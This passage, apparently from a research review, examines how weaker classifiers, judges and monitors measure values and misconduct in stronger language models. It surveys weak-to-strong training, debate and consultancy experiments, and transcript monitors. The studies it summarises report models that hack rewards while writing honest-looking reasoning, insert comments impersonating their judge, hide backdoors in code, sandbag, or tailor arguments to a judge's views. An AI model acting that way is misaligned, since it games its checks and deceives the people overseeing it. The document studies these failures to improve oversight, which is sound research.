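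None of these rules shows what training did to the model. With ambiguous answers excluded, the Subordinate model also agrees with over 90% of the statements about consequences, duties and virtues, so its 87% agreement on deference may reflect a general reluctance to disagree. Del Pinal and colleagues read the answers themselves and concluded that the model had learned to hedge excessively, which seems the safest description.

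Some of the ambiguity may come from the set-up. The researchers cut answers off at 80 tokens (roughly 60 words), so a model that began with reservations may never have reached its conclusion. They also gave the judge conflicting instructions, to classify hedging as ambiguous but to "look past surface-level qualifications" to the model's actual position. A capability gap can't be the explanation, because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, is far more capable than Mistral-7B.

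A fixed weight for hedges looks hard to justify. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked people for the lowest and highest confidence suggested by each wording of hedged answers to factual questions. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. If people read hedged values just as loosely, a 23-point range centred on a weight of 0.3 would rank the Subordinate model first at one end and last at the other. Italian and Hindi speakers also read expressions of low certainty as more confident than several other groups did, so one weight would not suit a multilingual comparison.

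The same hedge can also reflect different levels of confidence when a model uses it in different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. They then used the average confidence associated with each hedge to predict the model's confidence in other statements. The average error rose from 11 percentage points on the same task to 26 on a different one for GPT-5, but only from 8 to 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So "perhaps" may express real doubt in one kind of conversation but little more than politeness in another.

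This instability matters most to an auditor who wants to infer which values the model holds. But even when counting only expressed values, it makes sense to label hedged expressions separately and report the count with and without them. For the Subordinate model, that would give a range from 33% to 95%, which reflects how little can be concluded from the answers. Anthropic's labels for Claude only mark a value as present or absent, so Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether each hedged expression counted, including those from Opus 4.7, which users say hedges more than other models.

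### Writers of different ability

None of these studies measures whether a value classifier misses more values as the writer becomes more capable. EMBER and the tests by Li, Kumar and their colleagues are about answer quality, and in the persona study a strong judge read a weak writer's text. The claim that classifiers will miss hedged values is therefore an inference from the finding that judges mark down hedged answers.

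The inference is plausible for classifiers trained on blunt text, such as party manifestos, because a hedged sentence looks less like their positive examples. It is weaker for prompted judges, for two reasons. A judge of quality may mark down a hedged answer because users generally prefer clear answers, but that preference is irrelevant to whether the answer expresses honesty. Also, the hedges in EMBER didn't change whether an answer was correct, whereas "perhaps you should tell the buyer" is a weaker commitment than "tell the buyer", so a classifier that leaves out the honesty label may be correct.

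Hedges can also add labels. The word "perhaps" is a sign of caution or humility, so a model that hedges often might gain labels for those values while losing some for the values it expresses with hedges. Its measured profile would then shift towards caution even if its advice stayed the same.

The worry about capable writers also depends on the assumption that they hedge or imply more than weaker writers do. In EMBER the researchers inserted the hedges themselves, so the results can't support that assumption. Greater skill could just as well lead to clearer writing and so make a model's values easier to recognise.

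Researchers could test whether a classifier's misses depend on the writer's skill or only on the form in which a value is expressed. They could have models of several abilities answer the same few hundred questions, each time stating a given value, qualifying it, implying it or conveying it by omission. People who didn't know which model had written a reply would first check that it expressed the value. If the classifier missed the value more often in stronger models' replies, even when the form was the same, auditors would need to measure its error rates again for each new model. If its misses depended only on the form, they could measure the error rate for each form once and then count how often each model uses that form.

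## Training strong models on weak labels

Even if a small classifier misses hedged or implied values, a stronger model trained on its labels might label the texts more accurately. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a general version of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), because people may one day have to supervise AI models more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisors and trained a strong model on its labels. The strong model usually became more accurate than the weak one. This is encouraging for anyone training a model to measure values, but it is little help to an auditor who only counts a small classifier's labels.

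### How much of the gap a student closes

The researchers first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. The accuracy of this copy is the ceiling, or roughly what the student could achieve with perfect supervision. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

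PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In one experiment, AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42%. A PGR of 0% would mean the stronger network did no better than AlexNet, and 100% would mean it did as well as when trained on correct labels.

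The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model's initial training used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest model's.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, as yes-or-no questions | above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student, up from about 25% |
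| Chess puzzles | from near 0% to above 40% | higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
| Reward models | about 10%, almost never above 20% | about 30% to 40% |

A *reward model* predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chat assistants. Predicting preferences is the closest of the three tasks to a value judgment, since a preference often depends on how someone weighs honesty against tact, or caution against usefulness. The low recovery on this task is therefore a warning about measuring values this way. To reach even the 30% to 40% in the table, the researchers had to use correct labels to decide when to stop training, which they describe as cheating.

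Labelling expressed values is a somewhat different task, though. Whether a reply expresses honesty is a yes-or-no question about one text, like the questions in the language benchmarks. Four of those benchmarks come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments that includes whether an excuse is valid. Burns and colleagues identified the benchmarks only by number in their results, so we can't tell how well students did on those four. Recovery for value labels could plausibly be as low as for reward models or as high as for the easier benchmarks.

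### Why a student can do better than its teacher

A strong model has usually learned a concept like honesty from its initial training, before it sees the teacher's labels. The labels mainly indicate which concept to apply. If most of them fit honesty and the rest fit no obvious pattern, the simplest thing for the student to learn is to label by honesty. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though larger models have more capacity to memorise them.

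*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can correct its teacher in a simplified setting, where examples contain easy signals, hard signals or both. In the car seller example from the previous section, an easy signal might be the sentence "be honest about the gearbox", and a hard one might be the advice to leave the repair quote on the passenger seat. The teacher can only learn easy signals, so it guesses at random when an example has only hard ones. When an example has both, the easy signal leads the teacher to the right label. The student then sees the hard signal alongside correct labels and learns to recognise it too. It can then correctly classify examples that have only the hard signal, including some that the teacher got wrong.

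The proof requires examples with both signals to be much more common than examples with only the hard signal. This may not be true of values in ordinary conversations. Huang and colleagues found that Claude seldom stated its values outright, so many replies would contain only the hard signal. The proof also concerns small networks of a kind used for images, so it applies to text only by analogy.

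Too much training can undo the benefit. When Oh and colleagues trained the student until it reproduced all the teacher's labels, its error rate rose almost to the teacher's. Burns and colleagues saw a similar effect in reward models. When the student was far more capable than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

### Mistakes that students copy

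A student model is least likely to learn mistakes that are random. In one test, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. But when they put the same number of mistakes on the longest questions, students learned the mistakes much faster.

The researchers also made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. An auditor who shows a small classifier's label to a strong judge and asks for a second opinion might get a similar result, although a judge not trained to match the labels should be less likely to copy them.

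A value classifier's mistakes are likely to follow patterns. If it omits the honesty label whenever a reply contains "perhaps", a strong model trained on its labels could learn that rule from relatively few examples. The small models in ValEval may have learned to treat replies about dangerous topics as dangerous, which would also be an easy rule to learn. So the mistakes that most distort a comparison between models may also be the ones a strong model is most likely to copy. Burns and colleagues' results on question length make this a reasonable expectation, though they didn't test hedges or values.

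*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses mathematical bounds to trace a student's limits to its teacher. Even a strong student needs a teacher that is accurate on new data and well calibrated, meaning that the teacher's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

### Repair in training and in measurement

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model expresses honesty in 100,000 replies. If she counts a small classifier's labels, her total will leave out every hedged reply that the classifier misses. If she instead trains a strong model on those labels and has it relabel the replies, it may find some of the missed ones. This doesn't make the original labels any more accurate, so the experiments support using weak labels to train a strong measuring model but give no reason to trust the weak labels themselves. If anything, when the strong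 model outperforms the classifier, that shows the classifier made avoidable mistakes.

The methods that improve students most do so by letting the strong model overrule its teacher. Burns and colleagues raised the PGR on language benchmarks to nearly 80% by training the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's verdict

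For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own verdict, rose to 0.75 during training. At that weight, if the teacher gives a reply a 20% probability of expressing honesty and the student's verdict is yes (counted as 1), the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried several methods in follow-up experiments, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

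Burns and colleagues set the threshold for the student's verdicts so that half of each batch counted as yes. This suited their benchmarks, which they had balanced to have about equal numbers of yes and no answers. An auditor trying to estimate a value's prevalence doesn't know the right share in advance. The researchers suggest estimating it from the teacher's predictions when the classes are unbalanced, but this would build the teacher's miscount into the student's training. The balancing made little difference in most of their tests. However, related methods did badly when one answer was much more common than the other, and for most values "absent" is much more common than "present".

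In the more recent *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a four-billion-parameter student on chat preferences labelled by a half-billion-parameter teacher. One of the agents' methods accounts for how reliable each label is. It estimates the teacher's true and false positive rates for different kinds of examples, then uses Bayes' rule to combine each label with the strong model's own prediction.

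Suppose a strong model assigns a 70% probability that a reply expresses honesty, but the weak classifier, which has a 5% false positive rate, has labelled honesty absent. If the reply is blunt and the classifier detects 90% of blunt expressions of honesty, the probability falls to about 20%. If the reply is hedged and the classifier detects only 55% of hedged expressions, the probability falls only to 52.5%, and the student still learns that honesty is slightly more likely than not. The method estimates these error rates without correct labels, by finding the rates that best fit the weak labels and the strong model's predictions. If the strong model misreads hedged replies in the same way as the classifier, it can't correct the labels.

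This method reached a PGR of 78%, and the agents' best method reached 97%. Two of the researchers had spent a week adjusting older methods and reached only 23%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. But the agents could score their ideas against correct labels as often as they liked, which an auditor without human labels could not do. When Wen and colleagues tried the error-rate method on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of questioning the model drew out opinions too weak to correct the labels.

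Researchers can also leave out doubtful labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gave each weak label a trust score and kept only the more reliable ones. Students trained on those labels matched, and sometimes surpassed, students trained on correct labels in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Leaving out doubtful examples does little harm in training, because the student needs only enough good examples to learn from. But an auditor who left them out of a count would remove many of the hedged replies, which would change the share being estimated.

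An auditor with access to a strong model may not need weak labels. On seven benchmarks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the model. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as training on correct labels.

### Testing students on other people's preferences

A strong measuring model trained on weak labels also has to work on texts unlike its training examples. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from teachers with 1 or 1.7 billion. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one dataset and testing on the others in the same group. The datasets differ in topic, reply length and the standards for preferring one reply to another. For example, human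 annotators supplied the preferences in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback.

The table shows the accuracy of the Llama models on two of the helpfulness datasets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and training labels | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher, HelpSteer3's own labels | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Student, teacher's labels for HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% |
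| Strong model, HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| Strong model, Anthropic Helpful's own labels | not applicable | 72.6% |

The student recovered 32% of the gap on HelpSteer3. It did little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful, but even the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored more than 11 points lower there than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful.

Across the tests on unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students averaged 6.37 points below strong models trained directly on those datasets. The change of dataset accounted for 5.22 of these points and the weak labels for 1.15. The students still beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests, so the benefit of a stronger student carried over, even if accuracy was sometimes poor. Penalising large changes to the student's internal representation of each reply reduced the loss from weak labels to 0.23 points, which left a total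 shortfall of 5.45 points.

This suggests that auditors who replace a small value classifier with a strong student will still need to check the student on each new model's replies. It also suggests that PGR is a poor guide when the teacher is close to the ceiling, where the raw accuracies are more informative. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen teacher was only 0.08 points below the ceiling, so the student's 0.82-point improvement on the teacher gave a PGR of over 1,000%.

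### The best teacher may not be the best classifier

An auditor who trains a strong measuring model may have several small classifiers to choose from as teachers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the most accurate one may be the wrong choice. "Value" in the title means a teacher's usefulness to a student, not ethical value.

Their argument divides a teacher's error into a part that the student can represent, and therefore copies, and a part that it can't represent, and therefore filters out. In the simplest case, with error measured as the average squared distance from the truth:

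teacher's error = copied part + filtered part

student's error = copied part + floor

The floor is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. The student beats its teacher only if the part of the teacher's error that it filters out is larger than the floor. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the student's error is 3 if it filters out the larger part of the teachers' error and 6 if it copies that part, though the teachers' average error is 5 in both cases.

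In simulations, the correlation between teachers' accuracy and their usefulness was 0.70 when their errors were unstructured, but only 0.34 when their errors were structured. The theory covers only students that respond linearly to labels, which excludes ordinary training of a whole language model. Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data, and they leave open how often accuracy and usefulness diverge in practice.

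They also prove that unlabelled examples can't always determine the best mixture of teachers, however many examples there are. In their proof, two teachers and their students make exactly the same predictions in two possible worlds, and only the unknown correct answers differ. The best mixture gives the first teacher five-eighths of the weight in one world and three-eighths in the other. A modest number of correct labels can resolve this, because there are always fewer unknown quantities than teachers, so three teachers leave at most two to estimate.

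An auditor choosing between classifiers could train one student on each classifier's labels and compare the students on a few hundred human-labelled replies from the model she wants to measure. If she planned to count a classifier's labels directly, she would have to compare the classifiers themselves, because there would be no student to filter out their errors. The two comparisons could favour different classifiers.

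## Weak judges hearing stronger models argue

Training a strong model on weak labels does not improve the weak model. Researchers have also tried to help weak judges directly, by having stronger models argue before them. In a *debate*, two strong models defend opposite answers to a question and the judge decides between them. In a *consultancy*, one strong model defends an answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Most of these experiments concern correct answers rather than values, but they test how a weaker judge responds to a stronger model's arguments.

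### Two debaters and a weaker judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of two-answer questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and the consultant defended the right answer in half of its sessions. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. For comparison, each judge also answered the questions alone.

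Three of the sets had questions about an article that only the debaters and the consultant could read and quote from. In five others, on subjects such as maths, logic and popular misconceptions, everyone had the same information. The last set used images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. Whether it beat answering alone depended on the task and the judge.

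| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with answering alone, same information for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

The gains on hidden articles came from the debaters' quotations, which gave the judge information it couldn't otherwise have. But every judge did best when it simply read the article. Similarly, the judges in Kumar and colleagues' tests checked claims better when they had the source documents.

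When judges had the same information as the models arguing, the benefit didn't consistently grow or shrink with the capability gap. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging arguments from copies of itself. Only GPT-3.5, one of the two judges in between, clearly benefited. Four judges are too few to establish that a moderate gap is best.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In six of the 12 questions about misconceptions, the wording was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer. This is a concern for measuring values, because many value labels also depend on which reasonable reading one adopts.

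### One author and no opponent

Much like the judge in a consultancy, a value classifier reads one capable author's account, and nobody points out what the author has left out. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, compare people who review a single model's answer to such judges. They note that many errors in earlier consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

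Suppose a reply to the car seller opens by praising honesty and then recommends clearing the warning light. An opponent would object that the advice contradicts the opening. A classifier reading the reply alone may label it "honesty", which it does state, and miss the willingness to deceive that the advice shows. The classifier also has less to go on than a judge in consultancy, because it usually can't ask the author questions.

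Ordinary consultancy exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied *open consultancy*, in which the consultant defends the answer it would choose. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the questions about hidden articles, 84% of those with shared information and 71% of those with images. The judges found it about as convincing when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly.

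Such a judge may be right most of the time because the consultant usually is, but its verdicts contain almost no information about which answers are correct. When a second debater argued against the first one's choice, judges accepted correct answers slightly less often but were much better at noticing wrong ones.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern when people judged 121 contested factual claims about COVID-19 with arguments from GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources. Their figures imply that people ended up agreeing with 84% of consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong, a difference of only 21 points. After debates, people sided with the correct debater 70% of the time and the incorrect one 30%, a difference of 40 points.

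The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also reached 70.7% accuracy after judging GPT-4o's debates, about the same as GPT-4o reached as a judge. After consultancies, in which the model argues without an opponent, Qwen's accuracy was 19 points lower and close to guessing. This was the largest drop of any judge in the study.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, so their accuracy fell as the consultant improved. If the same happened with value labels, the same classifier would be less reliable when measuring more capable models.

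### Leaning towards the more competent model

Judges may favour a more capable model's answers even when nobody has told that model to persuade them. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Calculation to Adjudication* with eight open models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, on three collections of maths problems. Each model wrote out its reasoning and answer. A judge then read two solutions to the same problem, in both orders, and decided whether the first, the second, both or neither was right.

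When exactly one solution was right, the two best judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, gave the correct verdict 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the collection. Gemma 2 2B was correct 23% to 28% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The researchers then divided these problems by which model had been right. For any two models, one group contained the problems only the better model had solved, and the other contained those only the worse model had solved. A judge that considered only the models' general competence would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

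The four largest judges came close to always choosing the better model's answer. Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the better model was right, and was often below 20% when the worse model was right. Across all the groups, the difference between the two models' overall maths scores explained more than 78% of the variation in a judge's accuracy (r² > 0.78).

Stephan and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards better models, perhaps because those models write more convincingly. As evidence, they show that 70% to 75% of the verdicts can be predicted from superficial patterns such as sequences of parts of speech. But some of the correlation probably arises because a problem that only the weaker model solves is likely to have a plausible wrong answer, which the judge may also choose. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of convincing writing from the effect of shared mistakes.

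If good writing sways judges, they might find "thoughtfulness" or "integrity" in a polished reply that shows neither. This would raise the false positive rate for the stronger model, whereas missing subtle expressions would raise its false negative rate. In maths, the judges still reliably identified the better model overall because their bias favoured it. The same bias could distort a comparison of honesty, because the more articulate model may not be the more honest one.

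### Newer judges

More recent experiments confirm that hearing a stronger model can make a judge less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about 100 specific questions in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges answered before and after hearing it.

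Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy and from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, though the second drop could be due to chance. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, made no clear difference to GPT-4o or two Gemini models, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate helped people more than it helped most of the models, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help them. But the researchers had balanced the participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left more room for improvement.

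*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Its experiments removed the assigned sides. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. In the debate version, another instance of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score over open consultancy.

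| Author and critic | Judge | Problems the author's model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
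| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the third pair has a smaller gap than the fifth but gained far more. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling solutions apart, and it also made the judges less careful. Without a critic, 67% to 82% of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts included the judge's own check, compared with 16% to 31% with one. With only five pairs, the critic's advantage remains a plausible hypothesis for why debate helps some judges.

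The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing. This suggests an experiment for value measurement in which a strong model writes one objection to each proposed label, such as "the advice to clear the warning light contradicts this", and the small judge then reconsiders. The auditor would first have to check against human labels that the critic recognises values better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether critics would help on tasks without a checkable answer.

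### When the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with ability across more than a dozen models. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that an overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A 400-point advantage means winning about 91% of the time. The researchers rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in four games. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' replies.

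In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This result depends on having two equally skilled debaters, whose improvements cancel out. A value classifier reads a single author, so no opponent offsets the author's skill.

Another of their games is closer to value measurement. One model hides a backdoor (a deliberate flaw triggered by a particular input) in a program, and another reads the code without hearing any argument. More capable models won more often when hiding backdoors, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Readers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a more capable model had written it. This is decent evidence that a more capable model's text isn't automatically harder to read, even when the model is trying to hide something. But the backdoors were often obvious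 to people, and subtler ones might have given a different result.

Engels and colleagues also estimated the success rate of a chain in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated 51.7% for debate and 9% to 14% for the other three games. In debate, a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. These figures are extrapolations, since the models they tested spanned only 274 points.

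### Training against the judge

The risk is greater when a developer uses the judge's verdicts as a training reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems, using approval from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The model's accuracy rose to about 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing critic. Nearly 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training.

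Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7% and largely prevented the decline. For comparison, training on correct answers reached 77.3%. A weakened judge was easier to exploit, though an extra round of rebuttal offset much of this. The critic's criticisms also needed a length cap, because without one it soon won almost every time by writing at length.

A value classifier could fail in the same way if a developer rewarded a model for receiving the label "honesty". The model might learn the phrases that trigger the label, and it would then receive the label more often even though its advice had not changed. An auditor should therefore be wary of using a classifier on a model that was trained with rewards from that classifier or a similar one.

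### Authors who aren't trying to persuade the judge

The drop in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy doesn't imply a drop of similar size when one Claude model labels another's ordinary replies. In most of the experiments in this section, the strong model argued for an answer to the question the judge had to decide. A model advising a user about a job may argue for taking it, but it isn't trying to persuade a classifier that its reply expresses ambition. The judges could also have ignored the arguments and answered the question themselves, whereas a value classifier has to rely on the reply because that is what it labels.

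Many questions that involve values also have no correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) comes closer to this situation by using subjective questions. The researchers recorded models' opinions, then described a judge with opposing views and let the models choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own earlier opinion. They were more persuasive when defending their own opinion, but their arguments against it received higher ratings for quality.

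If a test question reveals the questioner's opinion, the values in the model's reply may partly reflect an attempt to match that opinion. Auditors can check for this by asking the same question with the opinion removed or reversed.

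## Monitors of different sizes reading agents' transcripts

A monitor that looks for misconduct does much the same job as a value classifier. It reads a finished text instead of judging a debate, and the agent usually wrote that text to complete a task, not to persuade a reader. Researchers have also compared large and small monitors on the same transcripts, and these comparisons are the best direct evidence on how much the measuring model's size matters.

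Most of the experiments concern *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, or *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Both are easier to define than a value. Researchers can remove the flaw and check whether the score drops, which often settles whether the model cheated. No such test can settle whether a reply expresses honesty, so a monitor that does well on reward hacking may do worse on values.

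### Qwen monitors with 7 to 72 billion parameters

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on maths problems that contained a loophole. In one version, the problem number revealed the correct answer. In the other, the scoring program accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit these loopholes while writing reasoning that looked like an honest attempt. Qwen2.5 monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters then read the solutions and judged whether each was genuine.

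The larger monitors did better on all eight trained models, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

Monitor performance also depended on the ability of the model that wrote the solutions. The table gives the largest monitor's F1 scores, which, like macro-F1, penalise both misses and false alarms.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Answer given away in the problem number | Any negative answer accepted |
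|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.755 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.660 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.595 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.517 | 0.394 |

The monitor was always far larger than the models whose transcripts it read, yet it did worst on the strongest of them. Wang and colleagues explain that stronger models write better reasoning, which makes their hacks harder to detect. If stronger models' values are also harder to detect, that is another reason to recheck a classifier on each new model.

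But part of the decline may come from a lower share of hacks among the stronger models' solutions, because F1 depends on that share as well as on the monitor's error rates. If a monitor catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 20% of honest solutions, its F1 is 0.67 when half the solutions are hacks and 0.58 when 30% are. The share was probably lower for the stronger models because the researchers mixed hacked solutions with successful ones from honestly trained models, and a stronger honest model solves more problems.

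Their own detection method supports this suspicion. It doesn't use a separate reader, but cuts a model's reasoning short and tests how early the model can already give the rewarded answer. Its F1 still fell by about 0.05 between the smallest and largest Qwen writers, while the monitor's fell by about 0.14. The stronger models were therefore probably harder for the monitor to read, but by less than the table suggests. Engels and colleagues found that their readers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it, which is another reason not to treat the effect as a general law.

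### Cheating and honest failure

Small monitors have particular trouble distinguishing cheating from incompetence. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B match fictional orders with delivery records. The agent could see a score for the share of orders it had marked complete, which it could inflate by cheating or by making mistakes. In 60 runs, it tried to cheat 14 times and failed honestly 35 times.

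Three monitors read the same runs: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini could complete nine out of ten ordinary versions of the task, the 8B model two, and the 3B model none. One prompt listed the forbidden actions, and another defined cheating as anything that raised the score without real progress. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure with an inflated score. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

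| Monitor | Definition of cheating | Cheating runs flagged, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3B | list of actions | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3B | effect on score | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | list of actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | effect on score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | list of actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | effect on score | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |

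Changing the prompt made the 8B monitor either flag nearly everything suspicious or flag very little, but didn't make it much better at telling the two kinds of run apart. Gemini was better at this with either prompt. The estimates are rough because there were only 14 cheating runs, and the 95% intervals for the main comparison (0.64 for the 8B monitor and 0.80 for Gemini) overlap. A simple program that checked for the listed actions beat all the models, catching all 14 with one false alarm.

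More information sometimes made the monitors worse. The runs in the table came with extra notes on what had changed at each step. With the prompt that listed the forbidden actions but without these notes, the 8B monitor flagged 10 honest failures instead of 20, and Gemini caught 10 cheating runs instead of 6. In contrast, Kumar and colleagues' judges did better when given source documents.

The most useful result for value measurement comes from a form of cheating that neither prompt mentioned. In 5 scripted runs and 25 new ones, Gemini usually described the agent's action correctly but never flagged it. Given the full record without the extra notes, the 8B monitor flagged all 25 new runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described actions that the agent hadn't taken. With the notes, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

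A value classifier could go wrong in both ways. A capable judge may correctly interpret advice to leave a repair quote on the passenger seat as a way to inform the buyer, but not label it "honesty". A weaker judge may assign the right label because it misread the reply, then fail when the wording changes. An auditor who checks only the labels would see the first mistake but miss the second. Having judges explain their labels and reading a sample of the explanations could help catch it.

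### METR's labelled transcripts

The agents in both of these experiments were small. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of transcripts that includes more capable agents. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these runs, including 1,014 that were benign. METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed "benign" runs are mislabelled. A monitor that correctly flagged those runs would be marked as raising false alarms, so METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

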